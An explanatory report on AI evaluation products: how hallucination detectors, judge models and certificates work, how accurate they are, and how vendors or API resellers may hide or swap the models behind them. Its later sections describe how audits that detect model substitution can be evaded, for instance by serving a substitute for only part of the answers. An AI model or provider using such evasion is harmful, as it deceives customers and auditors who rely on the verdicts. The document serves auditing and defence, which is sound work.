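# Unverified AI evaluation products: hidden methods, vendor claims and how to check them

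## AI evaluation products and why buyers cannot easily check them

An AI evaluation product is a tool or service that scores, ranks or certifies AI systems or their outputs. Some vendors charge for these products, and others give them away. A company might use one to find out how often its customer-service chatbot invents facts, or to decide whether another firm's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) is safe enough to buy. Many vendors publish scores or accuracy figures without saying which model does the scoring, what data they checked it on, or who paid for the check. Buyers then have to decide how far to trust a product without knowing how it works or how often it is wrong.

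### Four kinds of product

Scoring tools, which do the narrowest job, take an output from an AI system and return a number or a verdict. The most familiar type is the hallucination detector, which looks for statements that are false or that the model's source material does not support. One current example is the set of evaluators in Arize AX, a product of the Californian company Arize. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026) describes them as running automatically and at scale, and as scoring responses for hallucination, toxicity and overall correctness. An engineering team can use such scores to decide whether an application is ready for release or whether a particular answer should reach a customer.

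Testing and monitoring platforms combine scoring tools with the other tools a software team needs. Braintrust, a San Francisco company, sells one to engineering and product teams, who use it to compare versions of an application, score each version's outputs, and monitor the application after launch through logs of every step it took. Arize AX is also a platform of this kind, so one vendor's product often includes both the scoring tool and the platform. Some of the demand comes from companies that build their own agents. Mark Tomlinson, who is responsible for software performance at the payments company FreedomPay, told TechTarget that there would be millions of home-made agents and that "most of them are untested". In a survey by Dynatrace, a Boston company that sells monitoring software, 67% of site reliability engineers (the staff who keep online services running) named AI model monitoring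 as their top use case. Dynatrace cited that figure to explain why it was buying Arize, so it is not a neutral measure of demand.

Public leaderboards rank whole models. The most influential is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena until recently. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and Arena builds its ranking from the votes. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that visitors had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their positions when they launch a model. The ranking is free to read, but since September 2025 Arena has also sold AI Evaluations, which gives enterprises, developers and model labs a more detailed analysis based on the same kind of human feedback.

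The customer for a paid assessment or certificate is usually the company whose system is being tested. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents that a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), most assessments take four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help to close them. They then run hostile test scenarios against the agent to look for failures such as hallucinations, leaked data and harmful outputs, and an outside auditor judges whether the evidence meets the standard. Schellman, which sells these audits, lists as likely customers companies in regulated industries and companies whose own clients have begun to ask for proof of good AI governance. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accounting and advisory firms, announced in May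 that its agents had obtained the certificate. But the person relying on that certificate is typically a procurement officer at an accounting firm, who must decide whether to give the agents access to client files.

AI evaluation has become a substantial business. In August 2026 Dynatrace (2026) agreed to buy Arize for $915 million, with about $815 million in cash and the rest in share awards for Arize's employees. Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported the deal complete on 2 October. Earlier in the year, the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse and Cisco bought Galileo. Arena's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $100 million by June, though its chief executive conceded that customers pay by use, so the income is not recurring in the usual sense. In October investors valued Arena at $3.1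 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Forecasts for the whole sector need more caution, because the projection in Dynatrace's announcement, more than $10 billion by 2030 for "AI observability", covers the monitoring of processors and infrastructure as well as the evaluation of what a model wrote.

### How to describe a tool's errors

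Anyone checking whether a scoring tool is right must compare its verdicts with reference labels, which are more reliable judgements, usually made by people, of whether each output in a sample is good or bad. This comparison is necessary because scoring tools can make mistakes. Many depend on a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, and a judge model can misread the answer it is grading.

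For a tool that either flags an output or leaves it alone, every comparison falls into one of four cells.

| | Reference label says bad | Reference label says good |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the output | Hit (A) | False alarm (B) |
| Tool leaves it unflagged | Miss (C) | Correct pass (D) |

If the letters stand for the number of outputs in each cell, the basic measures are:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly bad outputs that the tool flags: A / (A + C).
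- Specificity is the share of truly good outputs that the tool leaves unflagged: D / (B + D).
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly bad: A / (A + B).
- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are truly bad: (A + C) / (A + B + C + D).

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column of the table, so in principle they do not change merely because a customer has more or fewer bad outputs. Precision does change, because it is calculated from both columns. If two companies buy the same detector, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms at the company whose chatbot makes mistakes less often. All of these figures come from a limited sample, so each needs a confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the result.

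### Three complaints that often run together

Critics who call an evaluation product "unverified" may mean that the vendor has not disclosed its method, that nobody outside the company has reproduced a published result, or that nobody has checked the tool against reference labels. The method includes which judge model the tool uses, what instructions that model gets, and how bad a score must be before the tool raises a flag. If nobody has checked the tool against reference labels, the four cells above are empty. Documentation would answer the first complaint and an independent rerun would answer the second, but neither would fill in those cells.

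An AI evaluation tool can have a public method and reproducible results but still be inaccurate. Suppose a developer releases a hallucination detector as open code and names the judge model, and ten teams run it on the same answers and get the same scores. If the detector treats every rounded number as a fabrication, all ten teams will get the same wrong scores. To validate the detector, someone has to label a sample of the answers by hand and compare the labels with the detector's scores.

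Conversely, a vendor might reveal nothing about its detector but agree to run it on a thousand answers that an independent laboratory has collected and had experts label, without seeing the labels. If the laboratory then publishes the sensitivity and specificity, buyers know roughly how often the detector errs on answers of that type, even though they don't know how it works. For many purchases, the error rates are more useful to know than the method, at least until the vendor changes the detector. A vendor can also describe its method in full and report a careful comparison with human labels but keep the labels private, in which case outsiders cannot check the reported counts.

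The industry's vocabulary makes these distinctions easy to miss. When it announced the purchase, Dynatrace wrote that Arize's technology helps teams to "continuously validate AI behavior", and *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) repeated nearly the same phrase. "Validate" here means that the tool checks the customer's AI system, not that anyone has checked the tool. Neither text gives an error rate for the scoring.

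A tool can also be valid for one claim and useless for another. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), proposes asking what exactly someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. Companies often cite good GPQA scores as evidence that a model can "reason", which is a much broader claim than saying it answers such questions correctly. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users say it measures.

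The same questions work on evaluation products. Arena's original ranking rests on a method that anyone can understand, and it measures which answer people prefer. As The Next Web (2026) pointed out in January, that is a different thing from whether the answer is correct. A company that picks the top-ranked model because it wants the fewest factual errors is relying on a claim that the votes do not test. (Arena said in October that it had since begun to measure factuality too.)

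Certificates tend to cover less than vendors' claims suggest. Fieldguide said that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding work for accounting firms. Security specialist Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to read the report more narrowly, as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. Zeltser notes that AIUC has not defined "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. A buyer who uses that company's product in another configuration may be relying on something that no one examined. Zeltser adds that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the standard's safety and society controls.

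### Why competition does not sort good tools from bad

A bad AI evaluation product is less likely to lose customers than a bad product in most other markets, because its buyers cannot easily see when it fails. A company buys a hallucination detector because its staff cannot read every answer themselves. When the detector misses a hallucination, the answer goes out to a customer, and the buyer's records do not distinguish the miss from a correct pass. Customers will complain about a few of these errors, but most will probably go unreported.

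False alarms are easier to notice than missed errors, since an employee who reviews a flagged answer can often see that nothing is wrong with it. A vendor that wants renewals therefore has more to gain from reducing false alarms, which annoy the buyer daily, than from catching more errors that the buyer would never have known about. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to flag fewer answers, which lowers sensitivity.

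The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in his 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars prefer to keep them at that price, so the average gets worse and buyers lower their offers again. Some invented figures show how this could happen with detectors. Suppose a good detector costs its vendor $100,000 a year per customer, mostly for expert labelling, and is worth $120,000 to the buyer, while a poor one costs $20,000 and is worth $30,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart and thinks each equally likely will pay at most $75,000. The vendor of the good detector cannot cover its costs, so it either leaves the market or stops paying for labels. Once buyers realise this, they will pay no more than $30,000 and only poor detectors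 remain, even though every buyer would have paid enough to cover the cost of a detector they knew was good.

Evaluation products are harder to judge than used cars for two reasons. First, a used car's defects become obvious when it breaks down, but the buyer of a poor detector may never find out that it works badly. Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Second, Akerlof assumed that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but a vendor that has never compared its tool with reference labels does not know how well the tool works, and its salespeople may sincerely believe their claims.

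In other respects the analogy is too pessimistic. Akerlof's car buyer deals with a stranger once, while customers of evaluation products come back, and those who pay by use, as Arena's do, can leave without waiting for a contract to end. This gives vendors a reason to fix faults, but only the ones customers can see. It can also lower standards when the customer is the company being assessed. Zeltser observes that companies choose their own AIUC-1 auditor and that audit firms compete for repeat business, which may reward a lenient auditor over a strict one.

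Free trials also help. Arize, for example, offers a free tool called Phoenix that developers can run on their own machines. A team can easily use a trial to see whether the software is fast and works with its other systems. It can check whether the software's verdicts are correct only if it has labelled some outputs itself.

The biggest difference from the used-car market is that most companies buying a detector can tell a good answer from a bad one if a knowledgeable employee checks it against the source documents. They cannot afford to check every answer this way, but a few hundred labelled examples can expose a bad detector. The obstacle is the cost of even this limited test. The Next Web's January article described internal testing as "expensive and slow", and a company that runs a test bears the whole expense, while other buyers who see the results pay nothing. Each buyer therefore has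 a reason to wait for someone else to run the test.

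## How a scoring tool turns an answer into a number

A common output of a hallucination detector is a faithfulness score, the share of an answer's statements that the supplied source material supports. Companies mostly use it for chatbots built on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The usual calculation has five steps:

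1. Split the answer into statements.
2. Give each statement to a judge model, together with the source text.
3. Collect a verdict on each statement.
4. Average the verdicts.
5. Compare the average with a pass threshold.

The vendor makes a choice at every step, and two products that choose differently can give very different scores to the same answer.

### One answer, three scores

Suppose an online shop's chatbot finds a passage in the returns policy saying that customers can return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery, that the refund reaches the card they paid with within five working days, and that return postage is free. The chatbot tells a customer: "You can return the shoes within 30 days of delivery if they are unworn. We will refund the card you paid with within five working days. Return postage is free, and any post office will accept the parcel." The policy does not mention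 post offices.

The size of the pieces affects the score. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), a test of biomedical answers, splits each answer into units that hold a single piece of information and averages their accuracy. This method splits the chatbot's answer into six statements: the 30-day limit, the unworn condition, the card, the five days, the free postage and the post office. The policy supports all of them except the post office, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. A tool that scores whole sentences finds three, and the last one includes the post office, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67. If a language model does the splitting, it can also miss a statement. If it misses the post office, the score becomes 5/5.

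The judge model can check a statement only against the text it receives. If the tool supplies the shop's whole website instead of one passage, and the delivery page mentions post offices, the sixth statement becomes supported and the score rises to 1. A source text can also be too long for a tool. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, a test by a company that sells a detector, reports that Microsoft's Azure Groundedness Detection could not handle source texts longer than 55,000 characters. A tool that cut such texts short without warning would reject statements supported only by the missing part.

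Vendors also decide which verdicts the judge can give. If the judge can give half a point for partial support and does so for the post-office claim, the answer scores 5.5/6, or 0.92. The judge's instructions matter most for claims that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. The post-office claim passes if the judge is instructed to reject only contradictions, but not if it is instructed to require evidence.

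Averaging gives every statement the same weight, so an answer about a medicine with 19 correct statements and one invented dose scores 0.95, well above the shoe answer with its fairly harmless mistake. Padding can also raise the score. Four more statements copied from the policy would lift the shoe answer to 9/10. A stricter method fails the whole answer for one unsupported statement, which gives the shoe answer 0. *Deepchecks* (2026) describes an evaluation platform of that name, which has a similar rule for combining different checks. An answer counts as negative if it fails on retrieval relevance, grounding in the source, completeness or safety, however well it does on the others.

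| Method | Calculation | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six short statements | 5/6 | 0.83 | Pass |
| Average over three sentences | 2/3 | 0.67 | Fail |
| One unsupported statement fails the answer | – | 0 | Fail |

All three products could report their result as "faithfulness" without any arithmetical error. The strict rule suits a hospital better than a shoe shop, but it also means that one wrong rejection by the judge fails the whole answer. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported statements, and its errors are independent of each other, a flawless answer with six statements has a 74% chance of passing (0.95 to the power of 6), and one with 20 statements has a 36% chance.

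A chatbot's headline score is another average, this time over many answers. Suppose one answer consists of a single false statement and another consists of nine supported ones. The answers score 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. A vendor that pools the statements instead can report 0.9, because nine of the ten are supported.

### Agreement between metrics, and with people

These choices can matter because different methods often rank the same answers differently. In *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, Neloy and Islam (2026) ran 20 evaluation methods for RAG on the same 200 answers. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The median correlation between two methods was 0.21. Methods that use a judge model agreed better with each other,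 with an average correlation of 0.55. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, because the 20 methods include general measures of text similarity such as BERTScore, which was not designed to find unsupported statements.

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, July 2026) compared such metrics with human scores on a system that the French telecoms company Orange was building to answer questions in French. The metrics came from four software libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik). Employees wrote 96 questions based on a collection of 479 Orange business documents, and two evaluators scored each of the system's answers from 1 (off topic) to 5 (factual, relevant and with the right amount of detail). The evaluators' scores correlated with each other at 0.85, which is roughly the highest correlation with human scores that anyone could expect from an automatic metric.

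The four metrics called "hallucination" or "faithfulness" correlated only weakly with the human scores. Two came from DeepEval, one from Ragas and one from Opik, according to the chart in the French original, Brabant's *Évaluation de métriques de RAG dans un contexte applicatif*. RAGChecker's metrics correlated much more strongly. One of them, claim recall, reached nearly 0.7, even though it is supposed to assess the passages the search step found, not the answer. METEOR, an old measure of word overlap that some researchers consider obsolete, also did surprisingly well.

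Brabant expected the weak result for the faithfulness metrics, because they have no access to the reference answer. If the search step finds last year's price list and the chatbot quotes it correctly, the answer is faithful but wrong. The evaluators scored factual accuracy and relevance together, so a metric could measure faithfulness well and still produce scores that differ from theirs. The result is a good reason not to use a faithfulness score as a substitute for overall quality, but it doesn't show that the four metrics measure faithfulness poorly.

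The strong correlations also need caution because the study covers only one RAG system, so it cannot show whether a metric measures the quality of the answers or the ease of the questions. Brabant describes a hypothetical metric that measures only question difficulty. It would correlate with the human scores, since easy questions tend to get better answers, but it would be useless for comparing two systems because both would get identical scores. Claim recall may partly measure question difficulty too. A direct measure of the search step, the share of words from the correct passages that it retrieved, correlated with the human scores at only 0.35.

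The sample is also small. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.35 on 96 answers is compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 0.51. The raw scores and analysis code are public, but Orange could not release the questions. Brabant did not intend the study to rank the libraries and recommends that future studies include at least two systems. The method is better at ruling metrics out, because a metric that barely correlates with the human scores is not measuring what the evaluators scored.

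Developers tend to report better results from their own checks. *RAGXplain* (2025) cites a figure from Ragas's developers of 0.95 for agreement with human annotators on faithfulness. *RAGChecker* (2024), written by that tool's developers, asked people to compare pairs of answers to the same question, which removes the problem of easy questions. On 280 pairs, the tool's correlation with people's overall assessments was 0.62, compared with 0.48 for a Ragas metric and 0.70 between the human annotators. Although this evidence comes from an interested party, it lends some support to Brabant's result for RAGChecker. In Neloy and Islam's comparison, RAGChecker belonged to a group of outliers whose scores were almost unrelated even to each other, so a metric can be an outlier and still agree with people fairly well.

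Some apparent agreement between a tool and human annotators is almost worthless as evidence that the tool works. *ragR* (2026), which presents a version of Ragas for the programming language R, reports that the tool's average scores were within 0.09 of the human averages in ten of twelve comparisons, each on 30 questions. But in two of its three experiments, the annotators rated every answer fully relevant. In those two experiments, the tool's average relevance scores were 0.95 and 0.88, so a program that always gave a score of 1 would have matched the annotators better.

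### How often judge models are wrong

In most of these tools, a judge model gives the individual verdicts, and researchers have tested such judges on several kinds of task. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), from the business-software company ServiceNow, tested them on tool calls, the commands an AI agent uses to operate other software. The researchers generated 3,808 artificial tasks with known correct sequences of calls and wrote each at three levels of difficulty. Five models attempted the tasks. Six judge models graded the attempts on choice of tools, structure of the inputs, order and completeness, and the researchers compared these grades with those of a rule-based scorer.

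On hard tasks, when the judges were not shown the correct sequence, Verma and colleagues found that their agreement with the scorer was 77–82%. Unrelated grades would get about 50% on this scale. Agreement for individual pairs of judge and tested model ranged from 69% to 85%. But for any one tested model, the best and worst judges were never much more than four points apart, so using a larger judge added little accuracy. A jury of all six did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Showing them the correct sequence helped some judges but reduced agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently because these two marked down attempts that did the same job in a different order.

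The experiments also measured the effect of some of the hidden choices. Asking for a separate grade on each criterion raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and tested model. For another, the gain was smaller, and agreement fell slightly on hard tasks. Changing the judge's default grade from 1 to 0.5 raised agreement on hard tasks by 5.6 points for the weakest tested model but by one point or less for the three strongest. Having the judge reason step by step made almost no difference. All of these figures rely on the rule-based scorer, which Verma and colleagues checked against one human annotator on 120 tasks, finding 92.7% agreement.

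Judges did worse in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a Yale and IBM study of agents that search for information and write long reports. The researchers used a language model to insert a single error into an agent's working steps or its final report, and people confirmed the error. This produced 472 pairs of original and flawed versions. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best success rates were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools and 47.5% for errors in the report.

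These rates count ties as failures, which helps explain why they look no better than tossing a coin. A judge that gave both versions four out of five failed the pair, even though it didn't prefer the flawed one. Giving both the same score would still be a serious weakness in a product that scores answers one at a time.

*Time to REFLECT* also gives good evidence for judging answers in parts. When GPT-5.4 judged individual steps instead of an agent's whole record, its success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on final reports rose from 32.5% to 56.9% when it judged them in pieces. However, some faults, such as drifting away from the question, are easier to see in the whole text.

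*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results, on replies from mental-health chatbots. Groups of three annotators, drawn from clinicians, administrators, patients and carers, found hallucinations in 87 of 4,418 replies. GPT-4o-mini detected 9.3% of the hallucinations, or about eight of the 87, and missed 90.7%. The paper attributes that figure to "GPT models" in general, but GPT-5 did better, though still very poorly, detecting 15.4%.

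The judges in this study saw only the user's message and the chatbot's reply. They had no source text to check the reply against, so they were not calculating a faithfulness score in the sense used here. The task was hard for people too. Hussain and colleagues measured individual annotators by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a score of up to 1. The average was 0.536, even after the researchers excluded everyone below 0.2, and licensed mental-health providers scored lower than members of the public. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore reflect disagreement about the labels, though that can hardly explain a miss rate of 90%.

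*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, March 2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. It tested 37 models as judges, with five prompts and 534 examples. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on questions such as whether a reply encouraged physical harm, revealed personal information or contradicted a reference answer. GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) and a few smaller ones agreed closely with the human labels. Most of the larger models had to reach an average F1 above 0.9 on part of the data to stay in the study. One person supplied all the labels, so the result shows agreement with that person's judgement.

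Differences between the tasks probably explain more of the variation in these results than the strength of the judge does, since GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o and still missed most of the mental-health hallucinations. A judge can identify instructions for a phishing email from the reply alone, but it needs outside knowledge or text to detect that a drug does not exist or that a cited document does not support a claim. About half of Biskupski and Kleber's examples were bad, whereas hallucinations made up 2% of the mental-health replies. Giving a correct yes-or-no verdict on a harmful reply is also easier than producing a score that has to fall when one sentence changes.

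So a vendor's evidence that its judge detects toxic replies is only weak evidence that it will detect an invented refund rule, even if one product offers both checks. Stronger models have been released since these studies, so the percentages may already be too low for a product that uses them.

### Side-by-side tests of detection tools

Published comparisons of whole products are mostly small, and some come from companies that sell one of the products. The research site AIMultiple, which makes none of the tools it tested, ran three detectors on 100 answers to factual questions. Half of the answers were hallucinated. *AI Hallucination Detection Tools* (Ermut, updated June 2026) reports that Weave, from Weights & Biases, classified 91% of the answers correctly and Arize's Phoenix 90%, a difference of one answer. With a sample of 100, a score of 91% is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere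 from about 84% to 95%.

A larger AIMultiple test, described in Dilmegani's *RAG Evaluation Tools*, covered the search step rather than faithfulness. Five products used the same judge model, GPT-4o, to score the relevance of retrieved passages for 1,460 questions. Weights & Biases, TruLens and Ragas were statistically tied at the top, as one would expect if much of a product's accuracy comes from its judge model. The surrounding software still seems to matter, because Weights & Biases did best on misleading passages in which the testers had swapped names.

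Blue Guardrails tested seven detectors, including its own, on 483 answers. Seven language models had written the answers in response to 69 questions from healthcare professionals, using official European documents on medicines as the source. The company's own product classified 94.4% of the answers correctly, and the other six scored between 53.6% and 62.3%. Blue Guardrails notes that a detector that flagged every answer would be right about 45% of the time, so one that flagged nothing would be right about 55% of the time. Vectara's detector, which had the lowest score, was slightly less accurate than that.

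Blue Guardrails' setup may explain some of its rivals' poor performance. The company chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 for the products from Vectara, Ragas and Amazon, and it appears to have used the same thresholds for the accuracy figures. When 45% of answers are bad, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.62 and flagging nothing gives 0. Tuning a weak detector for F1 therefore pushes it towards flagging nearly everything, which lowers its accuracy towards 45%. Microsoft's detector could process only 294 of the 483 answers because of its length limit, so its result is for a different and possibly easier set.

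The dataset also belongs to Blue Guardrails, and human annotators labeled it. If the company's detector uses the same definition of a hallucination as those annotators, it has an advantage over products that use a different one. The 94.4% figure may still be correct, but a 32-point lead in a vendor's own test needs confirmation on data the vendor did not choose.

Guardrails AI also came first in its own test, the *AI Guardrails Index*, where its detector scored 0.766, just ahead of the open-source detector MiniCheck at 0.752. In Blue Guardrails' test, MiniCheck was one of the six products that scored no more than 62.3%. The two companies used different data, so both may have reported their results correctly, but a buyer who read only one test would have a very different opinion of MiniCheck from a buyer who read only the other. Vectara has added a second hallucination leaderboard alongside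 the one based on its own detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the company saw limitations in current detection methods, and that the new leaderboard uses a judge model with examples of hallucinations labelled by people.

### The settings a score needs

A report that a chatbot's faithfulness is 0.83 leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to interpret it. For the shoe shop, a usable version might read as follows:

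> The tool split each answer into single facts. A judge model, identified by name and version, followed the attached instructions to compare each fact with the full passages that the chatbot had retrieved. It marked each fact as supported or unsupported, and counted unclear cases as unsupported. An answer's score is the share of its facts that were supported, and the overall score is the average over 500 answers. An answer passes if it scores 0.7 or above.

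If a vendor will disclose only part of this, the buyer should first ask which text the judge received and how the tool combined the verdicts. Those two settings alone can change the shoe answer's score from 0 to 1. The buyer should next ask about the size of the statements, because it decided whether the answer passed at 0.7. The exact version of the judge matters most to a customer who tracks the score from month to month, since a new judge can change the score even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

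## Hidden models and unannounced changes behind a hosted tool

A vendor can publish every setting behind a score and still run something else on its servers. A customer of a hosted hallucination detector usually sends it a chatbot's answer and the source text through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The detector returns a number, sometimes with a sentence of explanation. The processing happens in the backend, which runs on the vendor's servers, where the customer cannot inspect it.

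For the shoe shop's answer, the customer might see only "0.83", and not which model judged the answer, which version it was, or what instructions it had. The backend may send short answers to a cheap model and long ones to a better one, which engineers call routing. It may also store earlier results in a cache and return an old score when the same text comes in again. The tool may not use a judge model at all. A fixed rule could flag any number that does not appear in the source, or a contract worker could read the answer and choose the verdict. A person may well be more accurate than a model, and a fixed rule is at least consistent, but each makes different mistakes, so the customer needs to know what produced the verdict to know which mistakes to look for.

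### Another company's model under the vendor's name

A vendor that calls its detector proprietary may be sending each answer to an OpenAI or Anthropic model with a page of instructions. Using another company's model as the judge is not a fault in itself.

But concealing the rented model causes practical problems. Customers' documents go to a company they may never have approved, and the vendor does not control when the judge changes. The judge may also belong to the same model family as the chatbot it grades. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a system for building tests of AI agents, used GPT-5.5 as its grader and acknowledged that GPT-5.5 might prefer its own work, which would bias comparisons between model families in its favour.

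This kind of misdescription is hard to prove from outside, because a score alone reveals almost nothing about the model that produced it. Researchers can often identify a model by its "fingerprint", the characteristic way it answers certain questions, but they need text to do so. Even when a tool returns text, asking it which model it is doesn't help much. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*).

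A customer could instead send the same answers to a public model with simple instructions and see whether it makes the same unusual mistakes as the product. A close match would be weak evidence that the product uses that model, since Verma and colleagues found that different judges tend to make the same mistakes. The comparison is still worth running, because if the public model does as well as the product, the vendor adds little, whichever model the product uses.

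### A different model from the one named

Research on model substitution mostly concerns companies that sell access to language models, not evaluation vendors. It matters to evaluation vendors too, because a supplier can deceive a vendor that rents its judge, and the vendor will then report the wrong model to its customers in good faith. (Meta's entry of a different version of Llama 4 on a leaderboard from the one it released is a matter of selective reporting.)

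The cheapest substitute for an advertised model is often a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so needs less memory. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text by quantized models from text by the originals. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although in earlier research the same kind of classifier had been about 98% accurate at telling entirely different models apart. Benchmarks were little better at detecting quantized copies, because the two versions usually got nearly the same scores.

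The researchers also tried model equality testing, which compares many outputs from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. It could detect some large quantized models, but a provider could defeat it by using the quantized model for only some of the answers. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. Log probabilities, which show how likely each word was under the model, gave a stronger signal, but many providers do not release them, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison.

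A year later, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of substitution in the market of unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", which offer models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the developer does not sell them. The researchers found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services. They tested three services in depth, with eight models from each, giving 24 endpoints (one for each model at each service). A fingerprinting tool called LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 (46%) to a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

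Zhang and colleagues then measured the error rates of their methods on six endpoints they set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions, while model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of 24 genuine endpoints would fail on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. But the researchers based their three substitutions on swaps they had already seen in the market, and LLMmap may do worse on others. Two of the 11 failures also matched a more expensive model than the one advertised (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini). A reseller has little reason to make that swap, so LLMmap may have confused closely related models.

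A correct fingerprint did not guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but there it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. An evaluation vendor that accessed its judge model through one of these resellers could name the model correctly and still deliver bad verdicts.

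*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for providers that replace only some of the advertised model's answers. The auditor collects 200 answers and uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each one would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the test first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

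The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older methods, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), never detected it in the settings where the researchers compared the methods. The new test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. For one deployment of that release, it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when the old release wrote a quarter of them. An audit takes a few minutes of computing and costs less than 16 cents in API charges, but it requires the advertised model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their main models.

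Customers who receive only scores cannot run any of these tests on the judge. The vendor can run some of them on its supplier, and customers can ask whether it does.

### When the judge changes

Vendors update their judges for good reasons, such as the release of a better model or the retirement of an old one. A judge can also change without the vendor's knowledge. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers and recorded the probabilities of possible next words. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two would not share details and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of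 the changes may have been harmless.

A later method needs only the text that a model returns. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two possible first words, because even a small change to the model can make it favor one of them. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched the public changelog of the provider, Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. A vendor using that model as its judge would not have known that the judge had changed unless it read the changelog. They also cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

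The effect of a model update is hard to predict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient, and the result for Gemma was unclear. After the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-scoring group changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a customer who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem. The same version could still distinguish good work from bad when it reviewed code, so a vendor could test an update on one task and miss a failure on another.

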